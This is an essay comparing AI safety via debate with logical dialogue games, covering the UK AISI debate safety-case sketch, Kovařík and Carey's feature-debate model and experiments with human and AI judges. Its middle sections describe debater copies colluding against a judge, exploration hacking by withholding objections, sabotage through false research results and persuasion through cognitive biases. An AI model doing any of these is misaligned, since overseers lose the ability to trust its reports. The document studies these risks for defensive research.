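Irving and colleagues cite 33 works, but none belongs to the tradition of logical games, and none is by Hintikka, Lorenzen, Hamblin or Dung. They write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification," a training method that Christiano had developed with other colleagues. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, so the person can use it on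 even harder questions.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification through two definitions of PSPACE, one based on adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, and the other on procedures that call themselves to polynomial depth, which correspond to amplification. Their other main model for debate was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. They describe it as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. They also draw on legal argument and competitive debating.

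The 2018 paper does not cite the tradition of logical games, but its authors may have known of it. The acknowledgements thank the philosopher David Manley for discussions at a retreat in January 2018, but do not indicate whether logical games came up. The paper also does not cite a precursor from complexity theory that is much closer to AI debate than anything in Hintikka. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two competing provers with unlimited computing power who try to convince a verifier limited to polynomial time.

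Both traditions took the alternation of "there is" and "for every" from logic, which explains their resemblance more simply than direct influence would. The levels that Irving and colleagues go through to reach PSPACE form the polynomial hierarchy. Larry Stockmeyer described this hierarchy in detail in 1976 and presented it as an analogue of a classification of arithmetical statements by the American logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene had published his classification in the 1940s, before Hintikka or Lorenzen turned to games. Anyone who reads alternating quantifiers as moves by two players will arrive at something like Hintikka's game, even if they have never heard of it.

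### Links to the logical tradition in later work

The best-documented link is that Kovařík and Carey's effect rules draw on Prakken's work. They also cite a paper on game semantics, the study of logic through games, when they ask whether AI debate could compete with other ways of solving problems. Problems that can be recast as zero-sum games are promising candidates, because programs that play against themselves have become very good at such games. One of their two examples is theorem proving, for which they cite a 2009 game semantics paper by the logician Giorgi Japaridze. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Japaridze's "computability logic" gives sentences their meaning through games in which one player is a kind of computing machine.

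The other example, *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Xu and Lieberherr, 2019), follows "the idea of Hintikka's Game-Theoretical Semantics" to turn optimisation problems into games whose winning strategies correspond to solutions. A program then learns these games by playing against itself, using a version of the search method that DeepMind had used for Go and chess. *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a similar method to sentences with "every" and "some". So by 2019 other researchers had combined Hintikka's game with self-play, as AI debate combines argument with self-play. They needed no human judge, because a program can compute whether the last atomic sentence is true. But Kovařík and Carey cite this work only as an example of recasting problems as games, so the citation does not show that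 Hintikka influenced the design of AI debate.

Later theory has mostly stayed close to computer science and economics. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe their work as building on the 2018 proposal and on *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. They credit Feige and Kilian but do not mention logical games in their account of related work. They also add the requirement that the honest debater be able to carry out its winning strategy in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas Hintikka's and Lorenzen's definitions require only that a winning strategy exist.

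Papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on debate and results on circuits, randomised computation and communication between computers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) relates its findings to complexity theory, safety cases and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design incentives. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning that debate is zero-sum without analysing the game, and compares itself only with other papers on AI debate.

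*Elenchus* (2026) is closer to the logical tradition and cites Dung and Dutilh Novaes, but it uses dialogues between a prover and a sceptic to build collections of knowledge, which is not the purpose of AI debate.

The word "debate" in a logic paper is not by itself evidence of contact with AI safety research. *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (2020) uses it for a play of Lorenzen's game, and Coquand's *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (2026) uses it as a technical term for sequences of moves in a game about classical logic. Both games are ways of studying proofs, and neither involves supervising an AI system.

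## Why would the opponent really oppose?

A winning strategy succeeds whatever the other player does, so truth and validity can be defined in terms of games without explaining why the other player would want to win. The logician Wilfrid Hodges thinks that anyone who uses games to explain logic needs to explain that motive. It also matters in practice for AI debate, because a judge learns little from two debaters who don't really oppose each other.

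### The Dawkins question

Logicians could define most of what these games give them without mentioning a game. For example, they can define validity through proofs and then show that a winning strategy amounts to a proof. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges writes that people find the game version better because it gives the player a motive, which is to win. But this motive explains something only if we know what the player would achieve by winning. Hodges therefore asks for a realistic story about someone with an understandable aim, who achieves it exactly when they win the game. He calls this the *Dawkins question*, because the biologist Richard Dawkins had asked in 1982 whose good the strategies in evolutionary games serve.

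Hintikka raised this question in 1973 and answered that the verifier is looking for an object and can never rely on Nature, the falsifier, to provide it, so only a winning strategy makes the search safe. Hodges finds this unconvincing, because Nature's motives make no difference and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. The number game supports both objections. "Add one" wins whether the doubter picks numbers out of malice, rolls dice or tries to be kind, and the defender doesn't search for 41 after hearing 40. Hodges suggests that it may be more helpful to think of the verifier's winning strategy as a kind of proof, possibly an infinitely long one.

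Lorenzen claimed that his dialogues justified both intuitionistic and classical logic. Hodges replies that a justification needs a convincing answer to the Dawkins question, and that Lorenzen never gave one. Some of Lorenzen's "attacks" look like help. Suppose a student in an oral exam has to prove "A and B", and the examiner asks her to prove only A. Lorenzen's rules count this as an attack, but it saves her work, especially if A is the easier half. If she has to prove "A implies B", the examiner may offer to assume A and ask her to derive B. This also counts as an attack, and she will probably be grateful for it too.

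In some logical games, it is misleading to call the players opponents. Logicians use *forcing games* to construct infinite structures with properties they want, and Hodges compares these to a house that infinitely many builders are working on. One has to install a bath, another has to wallpaper the hall, and each gets infinitely many turns on the site. To show that the house can be finished, we imagine a separate game for each builder, in which all the others together play the opponent, even though they may want that builder to succeed. If every builder has a winning strategy in their own game, they can all follow their strategies on the same house and all win.

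Hodges's objection is about what the games explain. It doesn't affect the theorems, since Felscher's proof that winning strategies match intuitionistic proofs doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a 2001 debate with Krabbe about Lorenzen's dialogues, Hodges concluded that games provide helpful metaphors and representations of logical notions, but no real analysis of them.

### Beating someone on their own terms

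Krabbe replied in *Dialogue Logic Restituted* with a story of the kind Hodges had asked for. Abelard defends a whole philosophical position, and Eloise wants to criticise it without putting forward a position of her own. Abelard believes in God, so Eloise states, "If God is omnipotent, He can create a stone that He cannot lift." She needn't believe this herself; she claims only that Abelard can't reject it while keeping his other beliefs. If he does reject it, Eloise becomes the proponent of this one statement and Abelard the opponent, with his beliefs as the concessions she may use. She wins by showing that his position commits him to the statement.

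This gives winning a clear purpose. It also explains why the rules treat the players differently, which had bothered many of Lorenzen's readers. Eloise may rely only on what Abelard has granted because she is criticising his position, not describing the world.

Krabbe agrees with Hodges that an opponent sometimes helps the proponent, and he prefers the term "challenge" to "attack". But he thinks the dialogue is still a contest, because the opponent helps only when the rules don't allow a less helpful move, as also happens in other competitive games. An opponent who asks for one half of "A and B" may be keeping the other half in reserve for a later round. The players do cooperate in one respect, because both want to settle their disagreement and have agreed to take opposing roles to do so.

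Some of Hodges's worry comes from the gap between winning a play and proving a thesis. Krabbe adapts a list by Else Barth and Jo Martens from 1977 to show how much or how little Eloise may have achieved, from the weakest result to the strongest:

1. She has won one line of argument.
2. She has won every line of argument that Abelard brought up, until he could think of no more.
3. She has a strategy that would win against anyone who granted what Abelard granted.
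4. She has such a strategy, and everyone in their circle would grant the same things.
5. She has a strategy that would win whatever the opponent granted.

Krabbe considers all five legitimate. The mistake is to claim more than the dialogue has established, for example by announcing a proof after answering only the objections that one person happened to raise. A judge who trusts the result of a single AI debate risks this mistake, because the losing debater may have withheld a better objection.

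Krabbe's story only partly fits AI debate. His opponent never argues for anything and only asks the proponent for more argument, while an AI debater usually defends a rival answer. Krabbe notes that disputes where both sides have a claim to defend are more complicated than the ones Lorenzen's rules cover.

### Asking for reasons

According to the encyclopedia entry on dialogical logic, Mathieu Marion and Laurent Keiff read the dialogues as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". The phrase comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and Millson explains that it refers to the simplest practice in which people treat one another as making assertions and drawing inferences. On this reading, someone who asserts a statement owes a reason for it, and the listener has a right to ask for one. The opponent can ask without being hostile. The two players may have opposite goals within a play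 and still share the goal of finding out what is true.

In *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*, Rahman (2022) repeats an example from the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. A five-year-old runs to his mother and says that he can swim, and she replies, "Oh, show me!" She has challenged him, and he now has to swim, but she is not his enemy and may well hope that he succeeds.

Rahman thinks Hodges went wrong by analysing the games at the level of winning strategies. For Lorenzen and Lorenz, the meaning of a statement lies in single plays. To understand "A or B" is to know that whoever states it must choose a half when asked, and one can know this without knowing how to win. This answers Hodges well on individual moves, because we can now say what a challenge is for. It explains less about validity, because a speaker owes reasons to the people who actually ask, while a thesis is valid only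 if the proponent could answer every possible challenge.

### The sceptic in a mathematical proof

Hodges found Lorenzen's opponent too helpful. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who read the medieval obligationes as games, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the original dialogues are purely adversarial. In *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* (2020), she argues that neither Lorenzen's games nor Hintikka's give a satisfactory philosophical account of deduction, although both contain valuable insights.

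*A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015) summarises her own account, which treats a proof as a "semi-adversarial" dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. The prover asks the sceptic to grant some premises and then states what follows from them. The sceptic checks every step, and may offer a counterexample or ask why the step follows.

Rahman gives an example in which the prover claims that "p implies r" follows from "p implies q" and "q implies r". The sceptic grants both premises and also p, and asks how the prover gets r. The prover replies that r follows once the sceptic grants q. The sceptic sees no reason to grant q, so the prover derives it from p and "p implies q". When the sceptic asks why anyone should grant p, the prover can point out that the sceptic already has.

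This sceptic opposes the prover by demanding a reason for every step. But the sceptic also cooperates, by granting premises for the sake of the argument and by dropping an objection once the prover has met it. A sceptic who objected to everything or to nothing would be useless. In a talk at the Collège de France, Dutilh Novaes argued that real mathematicians take on both roles, for instance in peer review. Her examples included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture.

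Mathematicians write proofs even when no sceptic is present. According to Dutilh Novaes, this is because the opponent has become part of the method. A valid step has no counterexamples, so no sceptic could block it, and a mathematician who allows only valid steps has answered the sceptic in advance. French, in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, calls this the "built-in opponent" conception of deduction and takes the rules of inference to reflect the rules of dialogues between a prover and a sceptic.

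Rahman objects that this account borrows its rules from an existing proof system and adds the dialogue as an interpretation. The dialogue then can't explain what "and" or "implies" means, because the borrowed rules already determine that. The objection is serious for anyone who, like Lorenzen, wants to define the logical words through dialogue. It matters less for the Dawkins question, because the sceptic prevents a faulty proof from being accepted wherever the rules come from.

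In *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, Dutilh Novaes (2020) argues that the mixture of conflict and cooperation in an argument depends on outside circumstances, above all on whether the parties' interests conflicted before it began. Aristotle knew that cooperation can easily break down. *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* cites his remark that one participant alone cannot ensure that the common work is done well. He was thinking of an answerer who turns abusive, so that the questioner has to attack the speaker instead of the thesis.

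### Rules that the players would choose themselves

An account of a game based on the players' motives should ideally explain its rules too. *Logical Validity, Bounded Rationality, And Pragma-Dialectics* (2014) outlines an attempt to derive two rules of the dialogue game from what the players want, and refers to a paper by Genot and Jacot for the formal proofs. One is the formal rule, which prevents the proponent from being the first to state an atomic sentence. The other forbids a player to repeat an attack that the other player has already answered.

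The players in this model prefer short games to long ones and would rather lose than play forever. They can't see far ahead and can't estimate how likely the other player is to make a given move. So they follow the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preparing for the possible move that would hurt them most.

If the proponent states an atomic sentence before the opponent has, then in the worst case the opponent never states it and nothing supports the proponent's claim. The proponent can't tell how likely this is, so it is better to wait for the opponent to state the sentence first. Similarly, if a player repeats an attack, then in the worst case the other player gives the same answer and the attacker has only made the game longer. Players who want to avoid these outcomes would therefore keep both rules even if nobody imposed them.

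The derivation still takes the opposition for granted. It assumes that the proponent must win every play while the opponent needs to win only one, and Genot and Jacot acknowledge that this amounts to agreeing on the usual definition of logical consequence. Their result explains why people who want to win this game would accept its rules. Explaining why they should want to win it still requires a story like the one about Abelard and Eloise.

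### A reward for winning

In AI debate, a debater who wins receives a reward, but this doesn't show that the debater wants the reward. A reward in training is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system, so that whatever the system did before a high reward becomes more likely. Natural selection, Dawkins's own subject, similarly favours animals that leave many offspring, though an animal looking for food need not be aiming at offspring. Training can likewise favour debaters that win without producing a debater that aims to win.

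*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways training can fail. The reward may not match what the developers intended, or the system may behave as intended in training and then pursue something else in new situations. Suppose most false claims in training are also badly worded. A debater could earn a high reward by attacking bad wording, and would then let a well-worded false claim pass.

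In logical games, the opponent's motives don't matter, because a winning strategy covers every move the opponent could make. In AI safety debate, the judge, whether human or AI, sees only the opponent's actual moves. If the opponent isn't inclined to attack a false claim, the claim survives, and the judge may take that as evidence that it is true.

### Two copies of one system

Irving and colleagues borrowed *self-play* from the Go program AlphaZero, in which one system argues both sides of each debate and training reinforces what the winning side did. The system always faces an opponent of its own strength, even as it improves. But the two debaters are copies of each other and share whatever aims training has given them. If Dutilh Novaes is right that opposition depends on a prior conflict of interests, they are unpromising opponents, because only the reward sets them against each other.

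The risk is that the copies cooperate against the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each copy keeps quiet about the other's false claims. If each wins half the time, both average 0. A copy that exposed the other's false claim would win and get 1, so in theory training should end this cooperation. Copies that care only about reward have no reason to collude, but they would have one if both had another goal, such as getting a false result past the judge.

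Even then, training would correct them if one of them ever spoke up, because it reinforces whatever earns extra reward. But training can't reinforce a move that nobody makes. If the system would raise a certain objection in only one debate in a million, and training lasts for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that the objection never comes up. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a system avoids a rewarding move so that training won't reinforce it. One example from Buhl and colleagues is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

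The judge may also be part of the problem. People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so the plan from Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a model that simulates human judgement. This model might misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Because it need not be more intelligent than a person, the institute hopes that tests can show it is incapable of such deception. The institute leaves open whether this argument would work for a very capable judge.

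### What the safety case has to assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an isolated data centre for about twelve hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and hands over something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

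The sketch has to show that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, and that a system that plays well makes few mistakes. It also has to show that continued training keeps the system from getting worse while it is in use, and that the remaining mistakes can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues treat each of those mistakes as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it.

Showing that the opponent really opposes requires evidence about training. Training has to reach an approximate *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. UK AISI would check that further training brings little improvement and that the system's answers look roughly reasonable. Two colluding copies could pass both tests, since their results would be stable and a false answer can look reasonable. So the sketch also requires an *exploration guarantee*,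 evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried.

Nobody knew how to provide such a guarantee when the sketch appeared in May 2025. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas. One is to take many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and use it to estimate how much reward the debater should have been able to find. Another is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. The method resembles a test for a winning strategy, in which we hold one player's strategy fixed and look for a reply that beats it. But it works only if Bob looks for such replies. If he began as a copy of Alice and shares her tendency not to look, more training may miss the same objections again.

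With an exploration guarantee, developers wouldn't have to find out the system's goals. They would only have to show that it isn't giving up reward, whatever the reason. This would bring AI debate closer to the semantic game, where Nature's motives make no difference. Still, UK AISI calls it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main way training would fail here.

As a further check, the company in the sketch uses the final paper only if it survives several debates in a row. If a false paper had a one-in-five chance of surviving each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of surviving five. But if the debaters hold back the same objection every time, a paper that survives one debate will probably survive them all, and the extra debates add almost no protection against false papers.

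Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers a system's whole life and considers how to reduce harm at each stage. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism because it includes continued training and checks while the system is in use, but that training relies on the same debates, so collusion would weaken it too.

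Experiments had not settled this question by the time of the sketch. Buhl and colleagues cite studies up to 2024 in which debates made judges more accurate, at least when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Accuracy measures opposition only indirectly, because a judge can reach the right verdict while several false claims go unchallenged. UK AISI still listed as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, and wrote that very little was known about how serious exploration hacking is. A more direct test would be to collect false claims that a trained debater has refuted when asked, then count how often it attacks them when a copy of itself makes them in a debate.

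## What happens when a fallible judge decides the facts?

An AI debate needs a judge to decide who won, even if both debaters attack every false claim they notice, whereas the logical games do not. In a semantic game, the structure determines whether the last atomic sentence is true, and in a formal dialogue the truth of atomic sentences never comes up. A spectator can be wrong about who won either game without changing the result. In an AI debate, the judge's verdict is the result, so if the judge picks the wrong debater, that debater wins and training reinforces whatever it did to win.

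### Dialogues in which a player must give grounds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialogical logic, Hintikka and several later critics complained that the dialogue game is too formal because its players argue only about logical words. If someone says that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal, a listener can ordinarily ask how they know, but the standard rules contain no such move. In 2018 Shahid Rahman and three colleagues published a version of the game called *immanent reasoning* that adds this move. A player can support an atomic sentence with a reason, such as a passport for the claim about Diagne, and the other player can demand a reason if there is none. What counts as a reason depends on the subject, so claims about who is French would need different rules from those for claims about numbers.

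One of the encyclopedia's examples is a play about the thesis "2 is a natural number". By definition, 1 is the successor of 0, and 2 is the successor of 1. The opponent concedes at the start that 0 is a natural number. A player who has called something a natural number must, on request, call its successor one too.

1. The proponent states the thesis, and the opponent asks for its grounds.
2. Before answering, the proponent asks the opponent to say that the successor of 0 is a natural number. Having conceded this about 0, the opponent must comply.
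3. The proponent makes the same request about the next successor, and the opponent complies again.
4. The proponent now answers the question from step 1. By definition, 2 is the successor of the successor of 0, which the opponent has just called a natural number. The opponent has no move left and loses.

This time the players have argued about numbers, though the proponent still wins by using the opponent's own statements. That is enough for numbers, because the definitions leave no further facts to check. In the passport example, the rules can make a passport count as a good reason for a claim about where someone is from, but they can't establish whether this passport is genuine. The players could add rules for challenging the passport and the stamp in it, but each rule would replace the disputed fact with a smaller one, and eventually someone would have to examine the passport itself.

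### A judge who learns true facts one at a time

In AI debate, the judge is a person or a weaker AI, and can check only a few facts. Kovařík and Carey studied the effect of this limit in a model they call *feature debate*. The model describes the world as an infinite list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1. A fact with only two possibilities, such as whether an aircraft passed a safety check, is either 1 or 0. The answer to the question being debated is also a number between 0 and 1, and depends on some of the facts.

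1. Both debaters know all the facts. They state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. One of them, chosen at random, begins. They take turns revealing one fact each to the judge until both have revealed N.
3. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for all the facts, and updates on each new fact by the rules of probability. The verdict v is the answer the judge expects after seeing all 2N facts.
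4. The debater whose answer is closer to v wins. The first debater's reward is |v − a₂| − |v − a₁|, and the second debater's is the same number with the opposite sign.

The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true one, so the largest possible error is 1.

The debaters can choose which facts to reveal but never lie about them, since the judge could test a disputed fact and punish the liar. The judge never miscalculates. Apart from limited patience, its only weakness is that it treats every fact as if it had turned up by chance, when a debater picked it.

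If the debaters gave different answers, one of them wants v to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. With optimal play, v is therefore

max min max min ... v,

where the debater who wants a high value picks a fact at each "max" and the other debater picks one at each "min". This is the alternation of "there is" and "for every" again, with numbers in place of true and false. The result can depend on who begins. Call the two possible results *low* and *high*. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers for the debaters are exactly those from low to high.

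If the true answer depends on at most N facts, the debate produces the right answer. Either debater can reveal all of those facts alone, and the judge then knows the answer, whatever the other debater reveals. Low and high then both equal the true answer, and any other answer does worse. But if the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as 1 in the worst case, and for some questions it is 1/2 on average.

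### One fact too many

Suppose the question is whether an aircraft passed all three of its safety checks, and each debater may reveal only two facts. The aircraft did pass all three. The honest debater reveals two of the passes, while the other debater reveals the seat colour and the pilot's name. If the judge initially gave each check a 1/2 chance of success, the judge's final probability for "yes" is 1/2. If the judge initially gave each check a 1/100 chance, the final probability is 1/100, and a debater who answered "no" beats one who answered "yes".

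Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by letting each fact be any number between 0 and 1 and asking whether N + 1 of them are all exactly 1. A number picked uniformly at random from that range is almost certainly not 1, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 as long as one of the numbers is hidden. The estimate is wrong only if all N + 1 numbers are 1, which is extremely unlikely, so this is only the worst case. Kovařík and Carey call the question unfair because one side needs N + 1 facts to prove its answer while the other only has to avoid helping.

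Hintikka's game needs only one fact to settle the aircraft question, where the feature debate needed three. The verifier claims that the aircraft passed all three checks, the falsifier picks one, and the play ends with a look at that check. The feature debate needs more facts because it has no general claims for an opponent to attack. A judge who allowed for the debaters' motives would also do better. If the aircraft had failed a check, the debater who answered "no" would have revealed it, so that debater's decision to talk about seats instead is a reason to believe "yes".

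The second question is whether the number of passed checks is odd or even. Suppose again that each check is as likely to pass as to fail. As long as a single check is hidden, the judge cannot do better than 1/2, because that check determines whether the total is odd or even. With N + 1 checks, neither debater can reveal all of them alone, and a debater who would lose if the truth came out will not reveal the last one. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/2. Since the true answer is always 0 or 1, the error is always 1/2.

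General claims would help here too, because the debaters could keep halving the list of checks, as in the debate about counting primes, until they disagree about a single check.

### Stalling and the last word

An unlucky choice of question can also make the judge's opinion swing back and forth. Suppose each of ten facts has a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are 1. The question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Before the debate, the judge puts the chance at 9%. After seeing one 1, the judge expects no more and raises it to 92%. After a second, it falls to 7%, and each further 1 reverses the judge's confident opinion again.

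If each debater can reveal four facts, whoever speaks last wins this debate. That debater can reveal another 1, which reverses the judge's opinion, or something irrelevant, which leaves it unchanged. More generally, if both answers are between low and high, optimal play gives the last speaker a reward of |a₁ − a₂|. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference to who wins, this is a warning sign that the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Every answer from low to high is equally good for the debaters, and at least one end of that range must be wrong by half the range's width or more.

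A debater can also waste the other's time without lying. Suppose the aircraft is safe and the honest debater is about to prove it. The other debater truthfully reveals that the manufacturer has recalled a part in the left engine, and the judge's estimate that the aircraft is safe drops to almost zero. The honest debater now has to use a turn to reveal that mechanics replaced the part in March. In the model, both the problem and its solution were so unlikely that the judge had not considered either. A few more problems of this kind, or one whose solution takes several facts to explain, can use up all of the honest debater's turns.

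Some questions are easier because the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so the order of speakers no longer matters and both debaters present their strongest evidence. But the judge can still be far off if the debaters have few turns. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, two facts in favour of a claim each multiply the odds by 4, and ten facts against it each cut them in half. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 1,024, or a probability of about 1.5%. With two turns each, the odds are 16 to 4, or a probability of 80%. With ten turns each, the debaters can present all the evidence, and the judge gets the right answer.

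The debate can also be approximately right long before the judge knows everything if some facts matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a case where the first fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and each turn reveals only one binary digit of a fact. With N turns each, the error is at most 1/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. Nine turns each therefore limit the error to 1/8.

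These results all assume a judge who starts with the right probabilities and calculates perfectly. Kovařík and Carey propose modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and warn that the failures they found in rare worlds might then become normal. Finding out how often real judges go wrong requires experiments.

### Does debate beat a single adviser?

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. After the 2018 experiment with images of digits, researchers moved on to written questions, with people or language models as judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise the results up to 2024. Debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage was weaker when the judge could also read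 the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

Two newer experiments asked people about science and technology. In at least the second, the debaters had no hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on people who judged claims about COVID-19 in sessions that included 448 debates. The participants fell into two groups with different beliefs about the subject, and each person judged several debates.

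In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate or talked to one adviser, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which made three statements each of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges.

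| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | people | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 79.0% | 84.4% to 76.6% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, people were about ten points more accurate after debates than after talking to an adviser, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. The improvement after debate was statistically significant and the small decline with an adviser was not, but that does not show that debate was better than the adviser. The two groups started ten points apart and finished about nine points apart. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups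 of that size, a final gap that large could easily be chance.

The adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and for the false one in the other half. A person who always believed it would be right half the time, and people did about that well. This is a fair test of an adviser who may be lying, but it makes debate look better than it would compared with an adviser who says what it thinks is true.

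Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem. In their experiments, an AI system wrote an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and then argued that it was correct. In the debates, a second system, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. This judge saw the whole problem and the answer, so the debaters had no hidden evidence. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could check every verdict.

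The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1*, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are correct. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over a single adviser in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, including both that worked on logic puzzles but only one of the three that worked on programming. In one of these three successful pairings, the gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings. Scores rose mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

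### When a judge checks and when it only listens

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three successful pairs and the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was correct, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic named an input on which a program would fail, the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic, treating the critic as a witness whose opinion it should report. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the ones that benefited were also the most capable.

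A judge who works through the critic's input does something close to the last step of a semantic game, which is to check the small fact that the debate has led to. A judge who only counts opinions does not check that fact. Rebuttals did not help either kind of judge much. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, leaving the judge with only the answer and one critique, the scores hardly changed. They did not test whether rebuttals are more useful during training.

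The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had less to check because the questions concerned facts about the world. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the changes for GPT-4o and two Gemini models were too small to show whether debate helped or hurt. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debates, although this could be chance, and clearly worse after talking to an adviser. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates. Most of the AI judges were more accurate than the people to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

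The same paper cites two studies from 2026 that used debate to train AI systems. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training led to less *reward hacking* (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) than ordinary training with AI feedback. A judge's weaknesses matter more in training than in a single debate, because training rewards a debater every time it exploits one.

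### Persuading a judge without new facts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can win by style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had suspected that person. Both systems had to stick to the facts of the story, as the debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model do. The judges had not read the story and relied on what the debaters told them.

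Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They tried four methods:

- *anchoring*, which uses people's tendency to stick to what they heard first
- *verbosity*, which makes an argument longer
- *fallacies*, such as presenting only two options when there are more
- *jargon*, which makes an argument sound more expert

The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Including the unchanged versions, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

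Rewriting shifted the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any single method. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using such methods, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

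The experiment shows that people are open to this kind of influence even when an opponent can reply, but it probably overstates the usual size of the effect, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. They told the debaters to use these methods, so the experiment does not show whether training would lead debaters to discover them. It also did not compare debate with a single adviser, who could use the same methods with no opponent to object.

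People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the last speaker has the advantage, although they mention that anchoring could favour the first speaker in real debates. The experiment is not good evidence of anchoring, because the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier to solve. Across both speaking orders, people did about as well as they would have by guessing.

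The people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since better detectives may look for it anyway. But the result fits what Elasky and colleagues found about AI judges who checked the critic's claims.

### More than one judge

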